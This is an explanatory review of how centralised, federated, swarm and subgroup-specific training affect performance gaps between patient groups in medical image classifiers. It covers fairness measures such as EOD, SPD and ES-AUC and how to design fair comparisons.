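# Fairness across patient groups in medical imaging models: collaborative, centralised and subgroup-specific training compared

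## Three ways to train a medical image classifier on data from several hospitals

A medical image classifier is a computer program that estimates whether an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, shows a given disease. Developers train it on thousands of images that doctors have already labelled, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. Many hospitals have too few labelled images to do this well alone, and privacy law makes it hard to copy patients' images from one hospital to another. Developers have responded to these problems with several ways of training on data from many hospitals.

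A classifier can be accurate on average and still work less well for some patients than for others. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, reviewed 63 studies and found these differences by sex, age, race and skin tone in images of the brain, chest, heart and skin. Patients who share one or more such attributes form a subgroup. How hospitals train a classifier together may widen or narrow the differences between subgroups.

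### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the evidence for disease. Someone has to choose a threshold, and every image that scores above it counts as positive. (When there are several diseases to tell apart, the classifier gives a score for each and normally the highest determines the result.) Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags) and the false positive rate (the share of patients without the disease whom it flags).

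Developers often set one threshold for all patients, which can produce quite different error rates in different groups. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a classifier to sort mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, into low and high tissue density. They set the threshold at an overall false positive rate of 10% and compared images from three scanner makers. The false positive rate was 10.0% on Hologic images, 17.0% on GE images and 6.9% on Fujifilm images. The overall rate matched Hologic's because Hologic supplied 89% of the data. Patient groups can differ in the same way. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, cites an evaluation with one threshold set for a false positive rate of 20% across the whole cohort. For pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, performance at that threshold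 was 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across subgroups. A difference between subgroups in a stated measure is called a subgroup gap.

### Why errors differ between subgroups

The best-known cause of worse performance on a patient group is a shortage of training images from that group. Standard training lowers the average error over all the images, so large groups influence the model more than small ones. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, a chest X-ray model did consistently worse on the youngest and oldest patients, who were the least represented in the training data. However, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) point out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that scarcity does no harm where the same visual signs separate sick from healthy patients in every group.

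Disease rates can also differ between groups. If one racial group has worse access to healthcare and so more untreated disease in the training data, a model may learn to treat visible traces of race as evidence of illness. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives this as its example of a disparity in prevalence.

A third cause is that the same disease may look different or be harder to see in some patient groups. Breast tissue partly covers the lungs in a frontal chest X-ray, and Petersen and colleagues suggest this is one reason some chest diseases are harder to detect in women. However, Xu and colleagues describe one study that tested the idea directly and did not find support for it.

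Finally, the labels may be wrong more often in one group. Stanley and colleagues deliberately created this problem by changing the label from high to low density for 30% of patients with Fujifilm images in the second-densest of four categories. The true positive rate on Fujifilm images fell from 0.923 to 0.750, so the classifier missed one in four dense images instead of about one in thirteen. The rate hardly changed on other manufacturers' images.

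The damage stayed with Fujifilm because the network could recognise a Fujifilm image. Jones and Glocker express the general point with a formula. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for the diagnosis and $a$ for the subgroup; then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x).$$

The last factor measures how well the patient's subgroup can be predicted from the image. When the subgroup is almost certain, the sum shrinks to a single term, and one shared model can in effect apply a separate rule to each group. Otherwise, it applies the same blend of rules to everyone. Predictability varies widely between sets of images. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict sex, and their area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.986 on one set of chest X-rays and 0.642 on a set of retinal photographs.

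These causes usually occur together, and a measured gap is not enough to tell which of them are present, as *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* also cautions. Collaboration addresses only some of them. Other hospitals can supply the missing images of older patients, but they cannot correct another hospital's labels or make a lung easier to see.

### Centralised training

An invented example will serve for all the methods. Four hospitals hold 10,000 labelled images between them. (Papers call each such institution a site, client, node or party.)

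| Hospital | Women under 60 | Women 60 and over | Men under 60 | Men 60 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 800 | 1,200 | 400 | 4,000 |
| B | 900 | 600 | 900 | 600 | 3,000 |
| C | 300 | 700 | 300 | 700 | 2,000 |
| D | 200 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

In centralised training the hospitals copy everything to one place and train one model on the whole table. The computer takes a small batch of images, compares the scores with the labels, computes a penalty for the errors (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then it takes the next batch. Over many passes this drives down the average loss

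$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w),$$

where $w$ stands for all the parameters, $n$ is the number of images and $\ell$ is the loss on one of them. Each image counts equally, whichever hospital it came from. Older men make up 20% of the images, so they make up 20% of the average.

### Federated learning and FedAvg

Collaborative training leaves the images where they are and moves the model instead. Its most common form is federated learning, in which a central server coordinates the sites. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised the standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, at Google for training on people's phones. With hospitals in place of phones it runs as follows:

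1. The server sets up a model with starting parameters and sends a copy to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own images for a while, for example one or more complete passes through them.
3. Each site sends its changed parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving each site a weight in proportion to its number of images, and sends out the result for the next round.

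Step 4 in symbols is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k},$$

where $K$ is the number of sites, $n_k$ is the number of images at site $k$, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of parameters that site $k$ returns in round $t$. The four hospitals get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If some parameter comes back from them as 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, its new value is 0.39. On phones, the server picks a random fraction of the devices for each round; four hospitals can simply all take part every time.

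Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often does not produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-reading networks that had started from different random parameters, and the result performed badly. When both networks had started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round of FedAvg begins with the same model at every site.

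If each site made just one adjustment per round, computed over all its images, collaborative training would match centralised training, because the weighted average would equal one adjustment computed on the pooled data. Older men would still count for 20%. The methods differ because sites make many adjustments before averaging, to reduce communication, and each copy of the model drifts towards its own site's patients between averages.

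### Swarm learning

In federated learning, whoever runs the server still controls the merging. *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version with no permanent server. This version uses a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can secretly rewrite because the members keep matching copies.

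Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*, describe the procedure in the Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) software that most of this work uses. Each site enrols through a smart contract, a small program on the blockchain that admits authorised members. It then trains its copy of the model for a fixed number of steps and exports the parameters. The network picks one site at random as leader for each merge. The leader combines all the sites' parameters and sends the result back, and training resumes. HPE now offers the product only as a community edition, which Mantovani and colleagues say is limited to five nodes.

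The blockchain controls which sites may join, determines which one merges the parameters, and tracks the state of the shared model. It has no part in the learning itself. *Swarm learning for decentralized artificial intelligence in cancer histopathology* (Saldanha, Quirke and colleagues, 2022) describes averaging the sites' parameters at each synchronisation, much as in FedAvg. With the same starting model, local training and merging rule, there is no reason for swarm learning to affect any subgroup differently from federated learning. The blockchain also does not stop someone from probing the shared parameters for traces of individual patients. To protect against this, Saldanha and colleagues point to differential privacy, a family of techniques that add random noise.

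The merging rule deserves a closer look, because in practice it often does differ. FedAvg weights sites by their data. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues used a plain unweighted average unless they stated otherwise, Saldanha and colleagues tried both, and the HPE software also offers two kinds of median. This can shift the balance between subgroups. Older men are 10% of the patients at hospital A, 20% at B, 35% at C and 30% at D. If all four hospitals count equally, older men carry about 24% of the total weight instead of 20%, and younger men drop from 25% to about 21%. A study that sets an unweighted swarm against weighted FedAvg has therefore changed two things at once. (Anyone who reimplements the weighted average from the 2021 paper should also know that the printed formula divides by the number of sites once too often. Taken literally, it would shrink every parameter at each merge.)

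### Models that use only part of the data

A study needs a model trained without collaboration to measure what collaboration does, but papers use inconsistent terms for such models. A site-only model, also called local, standalone or single-node, is trained on one row of the table. Hospital C's site-only model is trained on 2,000 images from all four subgroups. A subgroup-only model is trained on one column. The one for older men is trained on 2,000 images from all four hospitals, and researchers may test it on patients from any subgroup. Per-subgroup models are a complete set, one for each column, and each patient is assessed only with the model for their own subgroup.

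Row C and the last column both happen to total 2,000 training images, which makes the two models easier to compare. The model trained on row C would probably fail on scanners and practices at the other hospitals that were absent from its training data, while the model trained on the last column would probably fail on women and younger patients. Each column also spans several hospitals, so they must either pool their data or collaborate to train a subgroup-only model on a whole column. Hospital D alone would have only 100 images to train a model for its younger men.

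Site-only and subgroup-only models are the same when each hospital holds a single patient group that no other hospital holds. If A held only the younger women, B only the older women, and so on, each row and each column would have only one filled cell. If each patient were then sent to the model trained on their group, these would also be the per-subgroup models. *On the Fairness of Swarm Learning in Skin Lesion Classification* (Fan, Wu and Li, 2021) used this design, with four simulated hospitals that each held one combination of sex and age. If a site-only model does badly in this design, there is no way to tell whether it lacked data from other hospitals or from other kinds of patient.

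### Two opposed expectations

Collaboration could be expected to narrow subgroup gaps because it gives a model more patients from groups that are scarce at a single hospital. Hospital D has almost no younger men in its data, for example, while a collaborative model learns from 2,500 of them. Fan and colleagues start from the idea that more diverse data can reduce the bias that comes from collecting data in single subgroups. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *FairFedMed*, likewise credit federated learning with "the structural potential to promote group fairness", meaning similar performance across demographic groups rather than across hospitals.

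Fan and colleagues also explain why the opposite result is possible. Training locally for several steps before each merge may produce a model that fits the dominant subgroups and neglects the rest. At hospital A, 70% of the patients are under 60, so A's copy of the model adapts to that group between merges. At hospital C, 70% are 60 or over, and C's copy adapts to them instead. When the server averages the two copies, it gives A's twice the weight of C's.

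Both arguments could be right, since they involve different comparisons. The first compares the collaborative model with a site-only model trained on far fewer patients. It doesn't apply to the comparison with a centralised model, which is trained on the same 10,000 images as the collaborative model, so those two differ only through the effects of local training and averaging. A collaborative model might well have a smaller gap than hospital D's own model and a larger one than the centralised model. An experiment needs both comparisons to test both arguments.

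## Choosing how to measure the gap between patient groups

Both comparisons need a measure of the gap, and the choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 patients aged 60 and over, of whom 400 have the disease, and 1,000 younger patients, of whom 100 have it:

| Subgroup | Sick, flagged | Sick, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over | 320 | 80 | 60 | 540 |
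| Under 60 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |

In both subgroups, the classifier finds 80% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. Some common measures still show a large gap between the subgroups. In the formulas below, $a$ is again the subgroup, $y$ is the diagnosis (1 for disease), and $\hat{y}=1$ means that the classifier flags the patient.

| Measure | Quantity compared | 60 and over | Under 60 | Gap |
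|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference (EOD) | $P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, a)$ | 320/400 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% | 0 |
| False positive rate gap | $P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=0, a)$ | 60/600 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% | 0 |
| Statistical parity difference (SPD) | $P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a)$ | 380/1,000 = 38% | 170/1,000 = 17% | 21 points |
| Accuracy gap | $P(\hat{y}=y \mid a)$ | 860/1,000 = 86% | 890/1,000 = 89% | 3 points |
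| Precision gap | $P(y=1 \mid \hat{y}=1, a)$ | 320/380 = 84% | 80/170 = 47% | 37 points |

### What each measure tracks

EOD measures the gap between subgroups in how often a model misses disease. If the EOD is 10 points, the model misses 10 more of every 100 sick patients in the worse-served subgroup than in the better-served one. EOD doesn't count false alarms, so a classifier that flagged everybody would have an EOD of zero.

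The equalised odds difference covers both kinds of error, and so also tracks the scans, biopsies and worry that follow a false alarm. *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on glaucoma detection, defines it as the larger of the two gaps:

$$\max\left(\max_a \mathrm{TPR}_a - \min_a \mathrm{TPR}_a,\;\; \max_a \mathrm{FPR}_a - \min_a \mathrm{FPR}_a\right),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. (Its name is easy to confuse with EOD, and abbreviations vary between papers, so check the formula.) With three or more subgroups the calculation uses only the highest and lowest rates, and the groups in between drop out. Li and colleagues warn that researchers designed EOD and SPD for comparing two groups and that both may be less informative for an attribute such as race.

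The precision gap concerns what a positive result means for the patient who gets one. In the example, a flagged older patient probably has the disease, while a flagged younger patient probably doesn't. A doctor who sent both straight to biopsy would do many more needless biopsies on the younger patients. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, list this measure under the name "well-calibration". It depends on the disease rate $\pi_a$ in each subgroup:

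$$\mathrm{precision}_a = \frac{\pi_a\,\mathrm{TPR}_a}{\pi_a\,\mathrm{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a}.$$

If two subgroups have the same error rates but different disease rates, their precision must differ unless the classifier produces no false positives. Researchers therefore can't expect a model to close every gap at once.

The accuracy gap is hard to link to any one harm, because accuracy combines missed disease with false alarms and also depends on the disease rate. A classifier that cleared everyone would be 90% accurate for the younger patients, 10% of whom have the disease, and 60% accurate for the older patients, 40% of whom have it.

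### Why SPD suits diagnosis poorly

A perfect classifier would flag 40% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones. Its SPD would be 30 points, worse than the 21 points of the flawed classifier in the table.

Forcing SPD to zero causes errors. If the classifier flagged only 17% of the older patients, to match the younger ones, it would miss at least 230 of the 400 who are sick. If it flagged 38% of the younger patients instead, at least 280 of those flagged would be healthy. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, cite a theorem that under statistical parity, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their disease rates. In the first case, the minimum error rates are 23% for older patients and 7% for younger ones, which add up to the 30% difference in disease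 rates.

SPD is also a poor guide to quality. Xu and colleagues give a toy example in which the classifier flags half the men and half the women, but is correct for 60% of the men and only 30% of the women. SPD makes more sense when a hospital is allocating a scarce resource. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, gives intensive care places as a case where parity between groups matters, because a place given to one patient is unavailable to others.

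### AUC, the worst-served group and ES-AUC

All the measures so far depend on the threshold. The AUC of a subgroup does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient in the subgroup gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy patient in the same subgroup, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_a = P(s_{\text{sick}} > s_{\text{healthy}} \mid a) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{sick}} = s_{\text{healthy}} \mid a).$$

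A lower AUC in one subgroup means that the model is worse at separating sick patients from healthy ones in that subgroup, and changing the threshold will not fix this.

Worst-group performance is the lowest value of the study's chosen measure $M$ in any subgroup, $\min_a M_a$. It tracks the harm to the patients whom the model serves worst, and it can't improve unless the model performs better for them. *MEDFAIR* suggests that it may suit diagnosis better than parity does, since the aim in diagnosis is to do the best for each patient and to do no harm.

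Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, wanted a single number that combined performance and equality. They objected that a model that is equally bad for everyone gets a perfect result on SPD and equalised odds. Their equity-scaled AUC (ES-AUC) divides the overall AUC by a penalty:

$$\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1 + \sum_a |\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_a|}.$$

If a model has an overall AUC of 0.80 and subgroup AUCs of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.82, the subgroups deviate from the overall AUC by 0, 0.10 and 0.02. These deviations add up to 0.12, so the ES-AUC is 0.80/(1 + 0.12) = 0.714.

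Other papers use the name ES-AUC for different formulas. *Fair Distillation* (2024) divides the sum by the number of groups, which would give 0.769 here. *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces the sum with the standard deviation across groups, which would give about 0.76. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) prints a minus sign where the original has a plus, which would give 0.909 and make the result rise as the gap grew. ES-AUC values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

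The original formula has its own weakness, because it penalises a subgroup for doing better than average. If the third subgroup's AUC improves from 0.82 to 0.90, the other two stay the same, and the overall AUC rises to 0.81, ES-AUC falls from 0.714 to 0.669 even though no subgroup is worse off. ES-AUC also doesn't show which subgroup is behind.

In Luo and colleagues' own results on real images, one fairness measure improved while another worsened. They trained a network to detect glaucoma from maps of the retina, then added a step that rescales the network's features separately for each racial group. The AUC for Black patients rose from 79.5% to 82.2%, while the AUCs for Asian and White patients hardly changed. ES-AUC improved from 77.4% to 81.0%, but SPD worsened from 12.0 to 17.3 points. The equalised odds difference also rose, from 13.9 to 15.2 points, but that change is within the variation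 between training runs. The rise in SPD is weak evidence of harm, because glaucoma was present in 61.4% of the Black patients in the dataset and 47.4% of the Asian patients, so even a perfect classifier would have had an SPD of about 14 points.

### Gaps between hospitals and gaps between patients

In research on federated learning, "fairness" often means site fairness, or similar performance at every institution. Site fairness can completely hide a gap between subgroups. If a model finds the disease in 90% of sick men and 70% of sick women at every hospital, and each hospital has as many sick men as sick women, then every hospital sees a true positive rate of 80%. The gap between sites is zero, even though the EOD between men and women is 20 points. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers and found several that did not specify whether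 the aim was to protect institutions or individuals. They point out that even when the participants are hospitals, the model's errors affect patients.

A second distinction applies even when a study does compare patient groups. It can measure the gap over all sites together or within each site, and the answers may differ. Here a model works better at a hospital with a newer scanner, and most of the men happen to go there:

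| Hospital | Sick women | Found | Sick men | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer scanner | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Older scanner | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Both | 100 | 66 (66%) | 100 | 84 (84%) |

The EOD is zero within each hospital but 18 points when the two are combined. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with college admissions. They also prove that the gap can be zero at every site and arbitrarily large overall. The reverse can happen too. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) explains that if women do worse than men at one hospital and better at another, the two gaps may cancel in the combined data.

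Wang and colleagues show that, for EOD and SPD, if the gap is at most $\alpha$ at every site, the overall gap is at most $\alpha + \beta$. Here $\beta$ measures how much the ratio between the two subgroups' sizes varies from site to site (for EOD, the ratio among sick patients). If the ratio is the same at every site, $\beta$ is zero and the overall gap is also at most $\alpha$. In the scanner example, $\beta$ is 3, so the bound gives no information, because no gap can exceed 1.

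Neither figure is wrong. The women in the example really do go undiagnosed about twice as often as the men. But the remedy is a better scanner, or a model that copes with the old one, and training on more images of women from the newer scanner might achieve nothing. A study of training methods should report both gaps. Averaging the within-site gaps does not give the overall one, but hospitals can calculate it without sharing any images if each one sends its table of flagged, missed and cleared patients for every subgroup. (The overall AUC needs more than these counts, because it compares the scores of patients at different hospitals.)

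### One threshold for everybody

Two subgroups can have the same AUC but very different error rates. Adding 0.1 to every patient's score in one subgroup doesn't change how often its sick patients score higher than its healthy ones, so its AUC stays the same. But more patients of both kinds exceed the shared threshold, so the subgroup has fewer missed cases and more false alarms.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested how common this pattern is. They took 13 publicly available image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and left them unchanged. On top of these they trained 133 simple classifiers: 117 for findings on chest X-rays, 8 for skin cancer and 8 for glaucoma. The study used more than 700,000 images from 10 public datasets. Each classifier had a single threshold for all patients, set to find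 80% of the positive images in a validation set. To judge whether a gap was larger than chance would produce, they resampled the test patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together, and corrected for the number of models tested.

Two of the chest X-ray datasets record race. Each comes from one US hospital. This table gives the number of chest X-ray models, out of 117, with a statistically significant gap between racial groups:

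| Test patients | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals | 40 | 70 | 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0 | 0 | 107 |
| CheXpert only | 0 | 0 | 54 |

Within MIMIC-CXR, the group with the most false alarms had a median of 12 more per 100 X-rays without the finding in question than the group with the fewest. In CheXpert, the median difference was 6. The pattern for sex was similar, with a significant AUC gap in only one of five datasets, mostly for an enlarged heart. For age, however, the AUC gap between bands within hospitals was significant in 64 of the 117 models. For skin and eye images, no AUC gap was significant, but every model had significant age gaps in both error rates.

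Groups may still differ in AUC where the table shows zero, because a non-significant difference does not prove equality, as Lotfinia and colleagues themselves say. The median AUC gap between racial groups was about the same in MIMIC-CXR alone (0.060) as over both hospitals (0.059). But MIMIC-CXR alone had fewer patients, so a gap had to reach about 0.08 before the test would usually detect it. The study gives strong evidence of gaps in false positive rates and does not rule out modest gaps in AUC.

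It also shows why one error rate is not enough. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged fewer healthy X-rays of Hispanic or Latino patients (a median of 13 in 100, against 28 in 100 for White patients), but they also found less of the disease in this group (50%, against 70% in White patients).

The researchers also trained some encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, but 75 of the 78 classifiers built on these encoders still had a significant gap in false positive rates within hospitals. However, they trained the classifiers on unbalanced images, so this does not establish how a different mix of patients would affect a model trained on it from start to finish.

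A comparison of training methods should report AUC and both error rates for each subgroup. If one method has a larger EOD but the same AUCs, changing the threshold may be enough to correct the difference. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the threshold before retraining, though they did not test such a correction. Reporting AUC alone would be as misleading as reporting EOD alone, because patients get their results at a threshold. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) also warns that similar AUCs can mask overdiagnosis in one group and underdiagnosis in another.

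### Levelling down

Any gap can close in two ways. Consider three invented models:

| Model | Sick women found | Sick men found | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Third | 84% | 96% | 12 points |

The second model closes the gap by missing ten more men in every hundred, with no benefit to women, which philosophers call levelling down. The third model finds more disease in both groups but has the largest gap of the three. Selecting a model by EOD alone would therefore favour the second.

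Many writers on medical AI consider it a mistake to narrow the gap by making a model less accurate for the group it serves better. Missing a man's tumour does not help a woman whose tumour the model also missed. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2026) calls such trade-offs ethically and practically unacceptable in diagnosis. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces the problem to strict egalitarianism, the view that justice depends only on equality, which it says the field adopted by default.

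Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, turn the objection into a test. They compare a new model with a baseline and accept a wider gap if overall performance rises and no subgroup loses:

$$\min_a \left[ M_a(\text{new}) - M_a(\text{baseline}) \right] \ge 0.$$

In a test on chest X-rays from five racial groups, a model that received the patient's race as an extra input had a wider AUC gap for lung lesions than the baseline, but every group did better. Another model, trained to discard information about race, narrowed the gap but made at least one group worse off. The evidence is thin, since the test set had only 3,403 images and a group could be included with as few as five positive cases. It is enough to show that choosing the model with the smallest gap can conflict with requiring that no group be worse off than under the baseline. The result also depends on the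 baseline, because a collaborative model might leave no group worse off than a hospital's own model would, but leave some group worse off than a centralised model would.

Most people who hold that equality matters in itself think other things matter too. They can say that the second model is better than the original in one respect, because it treats men and women equally, but worse overall, because more people go undiagnosed. Their opponents answer that an outcome can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. The philosopher Campbell Brown, whom *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* cites, responds that this objection fails unless the opponents explain what "better in a respect" means.

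The gap also matters for practical reasons. Belhadj and colleagues concede that their criterion may favour large, well-represented groups, where improvements raise the overall figure most. If every new model helped men a lot and women slightly, each would meet the criterion while the gap kept growing. Where a classifier's scores decide who gets the next available scan, better detection in men can push women down the queue, even if the model's performance on women has not changed.

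The egalitarian reply gives a reason to keep measuring gaps, but for diagnosis it does not make the second model a good choice. Both sides need more than the gap to judge a model, so a study should also report each subgroup's true and false positive rates, its AUC, and the numbers of sick and healthy patients used to calculate them. In the table above, the absolute figures show that the second model's gap is zero because both groups are at 80%, down from 90% for men.

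## Setting up a comparison that isolates the training method

Even a well-chosen measure is misleading if the models differ in more than the training method. One model may have been trained for longer, with a more favourable random seed or on images from newer scanners, and any of these can change a subgroup gap.

### Spreading the subgroups over the sites

The simplest design gives each site a single subgroup, as Fan and colleagues did, but it makes site and subgroup the same variable. Suppose hospital A treats only women and has an old scanner, while hospital B treats only men and has a new one. If a model detects less disease at A, either the patients or the scanner could be the reason. No statistical adjustment can separate the two, because the data contain no women from B and no men from A. The gap between subgroups within each site is also undefined. Researchers who divide one dataset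 among simulated hospitals avoid the scanner problem, but they still can't separate any harm caused by averaging across sites from harm caused by averaging across subgroups.

A little overlap between sites does not help much. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* gives an example in which one site has 90% women and the other 90% men. The overall gap between women and men still mixes the effects of site and subgroup, as in the earlier scanner example, and the gap within each site depends on the few people in the minority there.

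Skewed mixtures avoid this problem. *FAIR-FATE* (2022) draws each site's share of every combination of attribute and outcome from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. A single parameter controls the skew, and at very high values every site has the same mix. But disease rates and site sizes vary along with the subgroups, so any of these could cause a wider gap. *FedFACT* (2025) instead sets how strongly attribute and outcome are associated at each site, within limits that leave every site enough of each group to measure.

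The comparison is more informative when run at several levels of skew, including an even split. If the collaborative model has a larger gap than the centralised one even when every site has the same mix of patients, an uneven spread of subgroups across sites can't be the reason, and under-training is a likely explanation.

Real hospitals differ in scanners, labelling and referral patterns all at once, so they give the most realistic test but the least control. They are also hard to find in public data. Li and colleagues point out that CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are not divided into sites with different patient populations. Splitting one hospital into departments is a common substitute. In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026) compared seven ways of merging models, first across 12 care units of one hospital and then across 49 separate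 hospitals. The models predicted deaths in hospital from patient records, not images. The best and worst methods differed by 0.019 in AUC across the care units and 0.009 across the hospitals. The researchers think the merging method mattered more across the care units because the emergency department held 78.7% of the hospital stays.

### Which models to train

A full comparison needs four kinds of model: collaborative, site-only, centralised and per-subgroup. Leaving one out leaves a question open:

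| Missing model | Question left open |
|---|---|
| Site-only | Do a hospital's patients benefit from collaboration at all? |
| Centralised | Would the gap exist even if the hospitals pooled their data? |
| Per-subgroup | Does a subgroup do badly because it shares a model with others? |

*MedFL-Stress* (Naseer, Azhar and Butt, 2026) shows why the comparison should include a centralised model. The study tested segmentation models, which outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, and compared hospitals, not patient groups. The researchers divided the scans among four simulated hospitals and altered the images at three of them, for example by changing the contrast or adding noise. Performance was the Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst hospitals was 0.085 with FedAvg and 0.055 with the centralised model, so much of it was present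 without federated learning. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain how much federated learning added. The study also had no site-only models, so it can't show whether the worst-served hospital would have done better alone.

The per-subgroup models need their own control. In the four-hospital example, the centralised model trains on 10,000 images and the older men's model on only 2,000. If the older men's model does worse on older men, it may have had too little data. Comparing it with a model trained on 2,000 images drawn at random from all patients removes this difference in data size. If every model does badly on older men, including the one trained only on them, their images may be harder to read or their labels less reliable, and changing the training method may not help much.

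### Matching tuning, training length and stopping rule

A method can look worse than it is if its settings are poorly chosen. One such setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. Tertulino and colleagues' best method was SCAFFOLD, a variant of FedAvg that corrects for each site's drift. Its best learning rate was a hundred times larger for the 49 hospitals than for the care units. For the hospitals, tuning raised its AUC by 0.023, more than twice the difference between the best and worst methods, although this figure comes from one random split. Each method should therefore get a similar number of tuning attempts, all judged on validation data.

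Training length is harder to match, because models that make the same number of passes through the data can differ in how many successive updates they make. Suppose each update uses 100 images, and one pass through the pooled data gives the centralised model 100 successive updates. In a FedAvg round with one local pass, hospitals A, B, C and D make 40, 30, 20 and 10 updates at the same time. That is also 100 in total, but no copy of the model has made more than 40 successive updates. After 50 passes, the centralised model has made 5,000 successive updates and the collaborative one at most 2,000. Matching the successive updates would take 125 rounds, or 2.5 times as many passes through the data. In *PCHMR* (2026), a study of reconstructing body shape from photographs, which method had the larger training budget also depended on what the researchers counted.

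*Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset* (2025) shows how this can be mistaken for a flaw in collaboration. The researchers divided 50,000 training images among different numbers of sites. With fixed settings, performance after a given number of rounds fell as the number of sites rose, even though every site had the same mix of classes.

The safest course is to train every model until its validation performance levels off, and to report the number of passes over the data and the number of model updates. Training for a fixed number of rounds doesn't guarantee that every model levels off. In *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024), most federated methods ran for 300 rounds, which was enough for the fastest ones to level off but perhaps not for the others.

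The stopping rule must also match. Tertulino and colleagues kept each model from its best round on validation data. When they used the last of the 50 rounds instead, FedAvg's AUC on the care units was 0.084 lower, because it had peaked at about round 7 and then declined. On the 49 hospitals, the choice made almost no difference. They criticise an earlier comparison for taking federated models from the last round but the centralised model from its best epoch. That comparison found the centralised model ahead by 0.012. Its result may well hold, because its hospitals came from the same database as the 49, but the mismatch could easily have produced a difference of that size on other data.

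Under-training can also affect the gap between subgroups, because a model may still be improving on a small subgroup after its overall score has levelled off. A plot of each subgroup's validation performance by round will show this. If the curve for the worst-served group is still rising when training stops, at least part of the gap is due to stopping too early.

### Test patients, labels and thresholds

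All the models should be tested on the same patients, and none of those patients should appear in the training data. A common mistake is to split the data by image instead of by patient. Many patients have several X-rays, so a model may do well on a test image by recognising a patient from the training data. If older patients have more repeat X-rays, this inflates measured performance most for them and distorts the gap between age groups. Tertulino and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all of a patient's hospital stays in the same part of the data. When the data come from several hospitals, researchers should also check for patients who have attended more than one.

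A test set with many images may still be too small to estimate the true positive rate reliably, because only patients with the disease contribute to that rate. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) therefore treats the number of positive cases in the smaller subgroup as the effective sample size. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, and preferably more than 250 of each. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, instead recommends calculating the required sample size for each study.

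Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) show in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* that when a model can't tell subgroups apart, missed diagnoses in one subgroup's training labels can make the model perform worse for all patients while the gap between subgroups stays small. A study can detect this loss if it uses carefully checked test labels and reports each subgroup's results separately. Stanley and colleagues add that choosing a threshold on biased labels could itself harm one or all subgroups.

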